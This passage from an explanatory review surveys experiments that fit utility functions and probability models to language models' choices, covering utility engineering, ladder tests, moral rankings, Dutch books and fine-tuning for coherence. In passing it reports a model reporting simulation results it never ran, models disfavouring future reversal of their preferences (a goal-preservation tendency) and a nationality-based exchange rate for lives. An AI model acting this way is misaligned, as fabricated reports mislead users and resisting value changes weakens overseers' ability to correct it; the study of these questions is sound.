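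The choices were also hypothetical, since no model received any money or food, and Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker. Tak and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's low selling prices may come from training to be helpful, which could make a model name a fair price instead of a profitable one. A model's answers may therefore reflect the role it is playing more than what it would pursue if given its own task.

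The menus were also short. Most had two or three options, and those in Chen and colleagues' listed version had at most eleven. If Camara is right about limited agents, good scores on such menus are weak evidence of how well a model would do when it has to coordinate hundreds of decisions. Andrews found no study that tested whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could together explain a language model's choices under uncertainty, although a test much like Afriat's exists for this.

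A perfect score would not show what goals a model has. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and values, and therefore proposes penalties for inconsistency only in addition to other kinds of training. To learn what a model prefers, researchers have to fit a utility function to its choices and see which outcomes the function ranks highest.

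## Experiments that fit a utility function to a model's values

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to the answers of 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, each described in a short statement such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They concluded that coherent values emerge in language models as the models get larger, without anyone having designed those values.

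Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote stronger and weaker versions of some of the same outcomes and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models are. Both studies found that a model's answers follow a rough ranking, but they differ on how exact the ranking is and whether larger models do better.

### The Thurstonian model

Because a model's answers vary between runs, Mazeika and colleagues needed a formula that turns utilities into choice probabilities. They used one that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). For each question, the model acts as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with that average and spread, then chose the outcome with the higher draw. The chance of choosing x over y is

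P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better one 76% of the time. If the averages are 3 and 0, it does so 98% of the time.

By default, Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on pairs whose utilities looked close. They asked about each of these pairs 20 times, ten times in each order. A program then found the average utility and spread for each outcome that best matched the answers. The fitted function therefore consists of 1,000 numbers, far fewer than a list of preferences over every pair would need. This makes it more informative than Shah's construction, which can fit any behaviour because it copies that behaviour.

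### How well the utilities fit

In a later version of the study, Mazeika and colleagues added a baseline of utilities fitted to random answers. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, while the baseline predicted 50.3%. Utilities tended to fit better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided every pair.

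Utility functions also fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value lotteries at their expected utility. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. The trend was similar but weaker when the model had to judge the probabilities itself. One such case compared the statement that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election with statements about individual candidates.

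The lottery result is probably the most impressive in the study, because the Thurstonian formula doesn't guarantee it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices among lotteries, while the Thurstonian model derives them from how often the answers to a question vary. An agent could rank outcomes consistently and still show no match between the two scales.

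The utilities were worse at predicting answers that models gave in their own words. One question was which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 (8B) did so 36.6% of the time. These rates are well above chance when there are many paintings.

### Patience and exchange rates

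To measure patience, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount in one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely matched hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. For example, an agent might value $M in n months at $M/(1 + 0.1n). It would take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. If both payments were a year further away, it would value them at $455 and $479 and prefer the $1,150. Once the year had passed, it would switch back to the $1,000.

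Such an agent might pay to lock in the later payment and then pay again to undo its decision. An agent that discounted by a fixed percentage each month would never reverse itself. None of the four axioms involves time, so a hyperbolic discounter can obey all of them at any given moment. GPT-4o's answers imply a reversal only if the same curve applies from every starting date. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test that, because every choice included an immediate payment.

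Their most quotable result is that, by their measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the model's utility for N lives in each country, then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country were worth one life in another.

A logarithmic curve can turn a mild preference into an extreme exchange rate. Suppose the slope a is 0.2 for both countries, every spread is 1, and a model chooses 100 Japanese lives over 100 American lives 63% of the time. The two utilities then differ by about 0.46, which is 0.2 × ln(10), so the method gives an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. But the same model would choose 200 American lives over 100 American lives only 54% of the time. The exchange rate would be so high mainly because the model barely responds to the number of lives. GPT-4o's actual curves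 may be steeper, and any such bias is worrying, but an exchange rate on its own doesn't show how strong the preference is.

Some other results bear on Omohundro's predictions. More capable models assigned lower utility to outcomes in which their own strong preferences would later be reversed, which fits the prediction that an AI system will protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models resist having their values changed. More capable models also tended to dislike gaining power by coercion. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, regardless of capability.

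### Ladders

Ajayi and colleagues built a "ladder" of seven statements around each of 100 outcomes. The original statement is step 4. One valued feature gets weaker from step 3 down to step 1 and stronger from step 5 up to step 7. For example, the quality of a generator ranges from poor to excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people flagged 35 for revision, and Ajayi and colleagues dropped 46 of the original 146 after checking them with GPT-5.5.

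They then asked each model to choose between every step and the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair. A model that likes a statement more than an alternative should be at least as likely to choose an improved version of it. So the share of trials in which the model chooses the ladder statement should never fall as the steps go up. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, each model produces 3,000 of these win-rate curves.

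Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves never fell. The table shows this percentage for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
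| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning raised scores in the GPT-5.4 family by 17 to 33 percentage points. It made little difference for Nemotron and Opus, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score. Size didn't help consistently either. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

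The lowest score, 10.1%, came from GLM-4.5 Base, which has had only pretraining. Ajayi and colleagues say its curves trend strongly in the wrong direction. This is hard to reconcile with their trend test, which detects only upward trends and found one in 87.4% of the same curves. Without this model, the average is 62.8% and the range is 25.3% to 80.1%.

By topic, models scored best on statements about life and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about these topics in the training text. But only one ladder was about religion and three about personal freedom, so the pattern might come from a few unusual statements.

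### What counts as a failure

Unclear ladders are an unlikely explanation for the low scores, because when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time. A model contradicts itself if it prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the comparison statement, and the comparison statement to step 5, because those preferences form a cycle.

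Many drops in win rate don't involve a cycle, though. If the win rate drops from 90% at one step to 85% at the next, the curve fails even though the model prefers the ladder statement at both steps.

Random variation can also make a curve fail. Suppose the true win rate is 50% at one step and 60% at the next, and each trial is an independent draw. With 20 trials per step, the better statement will still win fewer trials than the worse one about 21% of the time. Now suppose a model's true win rates rise steadily from 20% at step 1 to 80% at step 7. The chance of seeing no fall between steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6 is only about 52%. Falls can also appear between the other steps, so the model would fail the test at least 48% of the time.

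This probably exaggerates the problem, because Ajayi and colleagues ran every trial at temperature 0, where a model should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. The 20 trials therefore contain little more information than two, one for each order of the options. They describe a resampling check that could separate noise from real reversals, but they don't report its results.

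A model can also pass without responding to the ladder. Half the trials put the ladder statement first, so a model that always answers "A" will choose it half the time at every step. All its curves will be flat, so it will score 100%. Flat curves can be reasonable, since even a poor generator is better than an asteroid strike, but they provide little evidence about coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without one.

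### Comparing the two studies

The results of the two studies are closer than they seem. A curve can fall at any of six points. If each point had the same independent chance of a fall, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a fall at about 8% of them. A noisy chooser also makes most of its mistakes between options that are close in value, as neighbouring steps on a ladder are, while three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are often far apart.

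Ajayi and colleagues also found that, for 95.1% of ladder-model combinations, knowing the step significantly improved predictions of held-out choices. So models usually respond to the valued feature in the right direction, as Mazeika and colleagues would expect, but not precisely enough to produce a curve that never falls.

The findings on model size may be compatible too. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from very small ones up to Llama 3.1 (405B), while most of Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons were between newer, more capable models. Coherence could improve quickly among weak models and then level off.

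The more important difference is that Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on new pairings of outcomes already in their list, whereas the ladders test whether the values behind a choice extend to variations such as a better kayak. The utility function can't predict how much a model would value that kayak, because it assigns no utility to anything outside the list. A good fit to pairwise choices doesn't guarantee that the model's values extend to such variations.

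### Averaging over the order of the options

Both studies average the answers from the two orders, which can hide a large effect of order. If a model always picks outcome x when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for x.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this averaging is justified because models express indifference by picking the same letter regardless of order. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when comparing $3,000 with a car. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over order also improved the fit of the utilities across many models.

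A preferential gap would produce the same answers. The changes to $1,000 and $10,000 were too large to rule out a gap, and a small increase, say to $3,100, would have been a better test. Mazeika and colleagues also treat more confident answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but an agent that is indifferent between many outcomes still has complete preferences. Their experiment therefore shows that larger models are more decisive, but not whether they have preferential gaps.

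### Moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model saw six sets of short vignettes in both orders. They kept the two orders separate, which gave twelve sets of 21 choices, one for each pair of principles. They read the probabilities of the two answers from the model's first token, which removes sampling noise but prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

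No model was transitive in all twelve sets. By the majority standard that Song and colleagues used for gambles, 36 of the 60 sets were transitive, including ten of GPT-5.2's twelve. Only eight of the 60 followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

A pass rate of 60% is much better than chance. If coin flips decided all 21 pairs, only about one set in 400 would be transitive. Each set contains 35 triples of principles, and if every triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. So even the low cycle rate that Mazeika and colleagues found could make many sets fail.

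The effect of order is more troubling, because the order of the two vignettes alone shouldn't affect a model's ranking. Reversing them changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and the second least bad after it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models became transitive, with similar rankings that put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of the models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Some of the variation between sets is legitimate because the sets described different acts.

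Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's inconsistencies come from several consistent rankings mixed together, like the votes of a company board. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking did.

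Chawla and colleagues' main argument against a single ranking uses a condition that holds when every option's utility is equally noisy. If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this condition even when the wording and order stayed the same. But Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the spread of utility differ between outcomes. If x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 5, a model that fits the formula picks x over y almost every time but x over z only 58% of the time. That breaks the condition, even though the model still ranks x above y and y above z. A cycle, in which a model usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x, is stronger evidence against a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues found some cycles, including one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices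 about whom the car should hit.

The extra rankings also don't necessarily represent different values. For OLMo 3 (7B), the mixture contained the equivalent of nearly five rankings of cities by population, although only one ranking can be correct. Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets met Song and colleagues' mixture standard. This standard tests directly for a mixture of consistent rankings, but it is very strict for decisive models. If a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time each, it must pick x over z at least 98% of the time to pass.

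*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted Afriat's test to moral questions. Each of 39 models rated from 0 to 5 its agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 further rounds, the model chose from a list of 100 sets of ratings. The lists changed from round to round so that agreeing more with one statement meant giving up something on another. No model was fully consistent, but seven were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers given the same lists.

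If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached that level by luck, so at least some of the results are probably real. But the seven included Llama 3.2 (1B), one of the smallest models, so the results don't suggest that consistency depends on size. Models could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to their values. They had to compare 100 rows of numbers, some always chose the first option, and the lists might have left out the answer a consistent agent would have chosen.

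### What "emergent values" means

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that values come mainly from pretraining, because the utilities of large models from different companies resemble one another. But they tested only chat models, which companies train to give answers that people approve of, so their experiments can't establish this. In the best comparison available, GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1% and GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5% in the ladder test with reasoning off. This suggests that most of the model's coherence came from later training, but Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by a different method, so the difference may not be real.

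Later training can change the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

It's also unclear how much a model's values depend on the situation. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors to them, or placed the questions after a long software task. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that preferences among countries shifted with the context in which a model was deployed. A fitted function may therefore describe a model in one role but not in another.

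Some evidence suggests that models represent utilities internally. In Llama 3.3 (70B), Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity almost as well as from the model's choices. This shows that the network contains information about utility, but not that the information guides its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that outcomes that models ranked highly failed to work as incentives.

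The evidence therefore supports the claim that many models have "emergent values" in the modest sense that a rough ranking of outcomes predicts most of their answers to forced choices. It doesn't yet support the stronger claim that a model has one stable set of values that it applies to new cases and tries to promote.

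## Experiments on whether stated probabilities fit together and guide choice

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs probabilities as well as utilities, and its probabilities can contradict one another even if its preferences never form a cycle. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. It should then consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the agent buys both, it spends $1.10 and collects $1 whatever the weather, and a set of bets that guarantees a loss, like this one of 10 cents, is called a Dutch book.

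The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that if an agent states probabilities for a finite list of events, either some probability distribution fits them all or someone can make a Dutch book against the agent, but not both. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent without waiting to see which events occur.

### Finding the largest sure loss

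For a longer list of events, a computer can find the best Dutch book by linear programming, a fast method for maximising a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. The researcher first lists the possible outcomes, here rain and no rain. The unknowns are a trader's stakes on each event, positive for buying a bet and negative for selling one. The program finds the stakes that maximise the trader's worst-case profit, with the sizes of the stakes, ignoring sign, adding up to at most $1. In the rain example, the trader sells half of each bet, takes in 55 cents and pays out 50 whether or not it rains, for a sure profit of 5 cents.

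*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this figure also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, which here means obeying the laws of probability. Lowering both numbers by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, would make them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would be enough.

The program needs a full list of possible outcomes, and 40 unrelated yes-or-no events have about a trillion. The researcher must also know how the events are logically related, although logical induction doesn't require an agent to know this. Experiments therefore use short lists of events with obvious connections.

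### Linked forecasts

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' probability judgments are inconsistent with the laws of probability in much the same ways as people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked models about the same event repeatedly, the answers varied most for events to which the models gave probabilities near 50%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten logical checks to forecasts about real events. They tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, and asked each question separately. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table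 shows five of the checks on questions from prediction websites. The last column is the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency and the Brier score.

| Check | Requirement | o1-mini's failures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 27% | 0.51 |
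| Conjunction | "P and Q" falls within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 0.68 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 |

A failure is a contradiction at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. Paleka and colleagues measured how bad a contradiction is by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices move with each trade, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. By their measure, 0.89 and 0.01 are more than five times worse than 0.5 and 0.6, though under the linear program the two pairs are equally bad because each sum misses 1 by 0.1.

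A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional check, because it would give 0.5 as the probability that both events happen, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That may be why the conditional check predicted accuracy best. Over all ten checks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 on these questions and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with accuracy almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency and accuracy may therefore come from better models being better at both.

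### Models from 2026

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including several from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that those ranges can form, using a separate session for each. They then measured the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers. Across 100 such cases, the average profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2.

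The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because nobody can predict a stock's next daily return very well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would score about 0.205 on these events. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

Across all five runs, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so its contradictions were not random noise. The contradictions got significantly worse when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70% or included a relevant news headline. They almost disappeared when a single prompt asked about all 14 events.

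Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and other public events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct Dutch books in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 (31B). Within a conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. Separate chats share no record, so someone who questions many copies of a model may find contradictions that don't appear in any single conversation.

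Coherent beliefs should also change correctly with new evidence. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 90% of class A and 30% of class B. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of class A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Filbry and colleagues gave models longer problems of this kind, with invented proteins and up to six experiments. The models' answers were far from the correct probabilities without a reasoning mode, but newer models came close when they used one. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it hadn't run, but it matched the correct probabilities once it could run code.

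*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's direct answer matched what its other answers implied. For example, a model might judge from a news source's record that the source is 70% likely to be careful, and that its report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely otherwise. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct answers differed from the implied ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively, even though each answer came from a separate session.

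Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from contradictions that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly cancelled out across the wordings and Gemini's did not, so combining answers to several wordings would help with GLM but not Gemini. Models that reasoned more were not more coherent. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote over 30 times as much per answer as Claude Opus 5.5 and was no more coherent.

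### Coherence and accuracy

If two answers that should agree differ, at least one is wrong, so incoherence is always a sign of error. Potash found that larger gaps between such answers went with larger errors within each of the seven models tested. But coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

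An incoherent forecaster can also beat a coherent one. Suppose one forecaster assigns probability 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, another assigns 0.5 to each, and it rains. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.025 and 0.25. Changing the first forecaster's probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15 would make them coherent and improve its average score by 0.0025 whether or not it rained. Only the average is guaranteed to improve, because if it rains, 0.85 is a worse forecast of rain than 0.9.

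This may help explain why a forecaster built by Paleka and colleagues became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. The forecaster generated related questions, adjusted its answers until they fitted together, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question.

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, compares bots with professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. Both comparisons score forecasts against what happened,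 so a bot could do well in them and still be open to a Dutch book.

### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

An agent could state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with four medical tasks. They asked GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, they asked the models whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

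The main test requires no assumption about the model's preferences. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision shouldn't provide any more evidence about that. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the condition and diagnoses 40 of them with it. If 20 of those 40 have it, but only 10 of the other 60 do, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

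All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often not by much. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether a higher stated risk moved decisions towards those that suit a sick patient. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed.

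Part of the failure may come from using separate sessions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that reasons afresh before deciding may therefore act on a different belief from the one it stated earlier.

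Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, avoided this problem by asking for the probability and the decision in the same response. They also stated the costs, so that each probability allowed only one correct decision. In one case, supporting a student unnecessarily costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

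Six small models, answering without written reasoning, contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Random choices would contradict them half the time. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the three best models. When the models answered directly, mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. The price of support has no bearing on whether the student will drop out, so this shift violates the separation between beliefs and values that Savage's theory requires.

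Stated probabilities and decisions fit together much better in more capable models. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of hundreds of cases involving kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its belief about the case, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. When the prompt described an action as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act, but the strongest showed little sign of this.

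These results are compatible with the failures in the medical tasks, because a stated probability can predict most decisions without reflecting every factor behind them. The connection between stated probabilities and choices may be weaker before a model reaches a decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed agents as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. The agents reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain changes in which action they favoured.

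### Testing beliefs and utilities together

In 2015 the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a way to test whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain an agent's choices. The agent repeatedly divides a budget between securities that each pay $1 in one state of the world, and the test uses only these choices, so the agent doesn't have to state any probabilities.

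Suppose an agent gets two offers concerning tomorrow's weather.

| Offer | Budget | Price of $1 if it rains | Price of $1 if it's dry | Payout chosen if it rains | Payout chosen if it's dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $120 | $70 |
| 2 | $10 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $7 | $12 |

These choices pass Afriat's test, because the agent couldn't have afforded the first bundle on the second budget. But no single probability of rain fits them if the agent is risk averse or risk neutral. Such an agent would choose a larger payout for rain than for dry weather, with rain at 60 cents, only if it thought rain at least 60% likely. By the same reasoning, its second choice means it thinks dry weather at least 60% likely.

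To test the general condition, the researcher pairs larger payouts with smaller ones, choosing the pairs so that every state and every offer appears equally often on the larger and the smaller side. The researcher then divides the price of the larger payout by the price of the smaller one in each pair and multiplies these ratios together. The product must never exceed 1. Balancing the pairs cancels out the agent's probabilities and the differences between its budgets, leaving only the requirement that it buy more where payouts are cheap. In the example, the product is 0.60/0.40 × 0.60/0.40, or 2.25.

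Echenique and Saito proved that a record of choices meets this condition exactly when it fits some set of probabilities and some utility function that is not risk-seeking. A risk-seeking agent could therefore fail the condition while obeying all of Savage's axioms. Andrews notes that a linear program can check the condition.

Andrews had found no example of this test on language models by August 2026, and nobody seems to have run one since. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on people's portfolio choices, testing both Savage's theory and alternatives that allow ambiguity aversion. Anyone adapting the design for language models would need to include those alternatives, because some models are also ambiguity averse.

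## Experiments on training models to follow the rules

Developers can change how a finished model makes choices by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they select. Buchanan and Foster used this method to give a small model a chosen attitude to risk. Researchers have since tried to train models, mostly small ones, to be more coherent. Coherence also sometimes improves when researchers are training for something else.

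### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task in which the best way to learn from evidence is known exactly. The model acts as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user, who may care about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then finds out which one the user wanted. There are only 624 possible users, so a simple program can keep a probability for each and update them by Bayes' rule. For example, if the user takes a $750 direct flight over a $100 flight with two stops, it becomes much less likely that the user cares mainly about price.

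When tested on new sets of flights, this program picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Gemma 2 (9B) scored 37% after one round and the same after five. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 (70B), rose from 45% to 58%. Prompts to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. They trained some copies to imitate an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight, and others to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The models had no training on hotels or shopping. The table shows percent accuracy after the final round.

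| Model | Imitated | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Nothing | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian program | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Nothing | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian program | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Nothing | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian program | 68 | 59 | 69 |

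Training on the Bayesian program's guesses works better than training on the oracle's correct answers, even though the program is often wrong. In the first round, the oracle picks the user's favourite before the user has revealed anything, which a model could not learn to do by reasoning. The Bayesian program's guesses depend only on what the assistant has seen, so a model can learn the rule behind them.

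The shopping result is the most useful because the task used descriptions of real products and nobody could write down the exact Bayesian solution. The models had evidently learned something about adjusting to a user's choices that wasn't specific to flights. They still weren't perfect Bayesians, since they agreed with the program only about 80% of the time on flights.

With human users, the fine-tuned models did better than the program. The program was built for users whose choices always matched their stated preferences, and people's choices sometimes didn't, so its perfect updating could produce worse results than the models' rough updating. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether this training would help models with a reasoning mode, which can come close to Bayes' rule without the training.

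### Training away drift

A coherent agent can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to answer A. That probability would rise to 90% after the model answered A and fall to 40% after it answered anything else. On average it would move to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the model were coherent, its current probability would equal that average.

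Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested for this kind of drift by having models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. Llama 3.1 (8B) drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Drift fell substantially, including on two sets of questions not used in training, and a second model showed the same improvement.

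Accuracy stayed about the same. The effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, was mixed. On one set of questions, with five sample answers in the prompt, the average mismatch fell from 0.107 when asking the original model directly to 0.067. On another set, with one sample answer, it rose from 0.125 to 0.194. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration. A model that always gave each of four answers a probability of 25% would never drift, but it would be useless.

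### Learning from consistent shoppers

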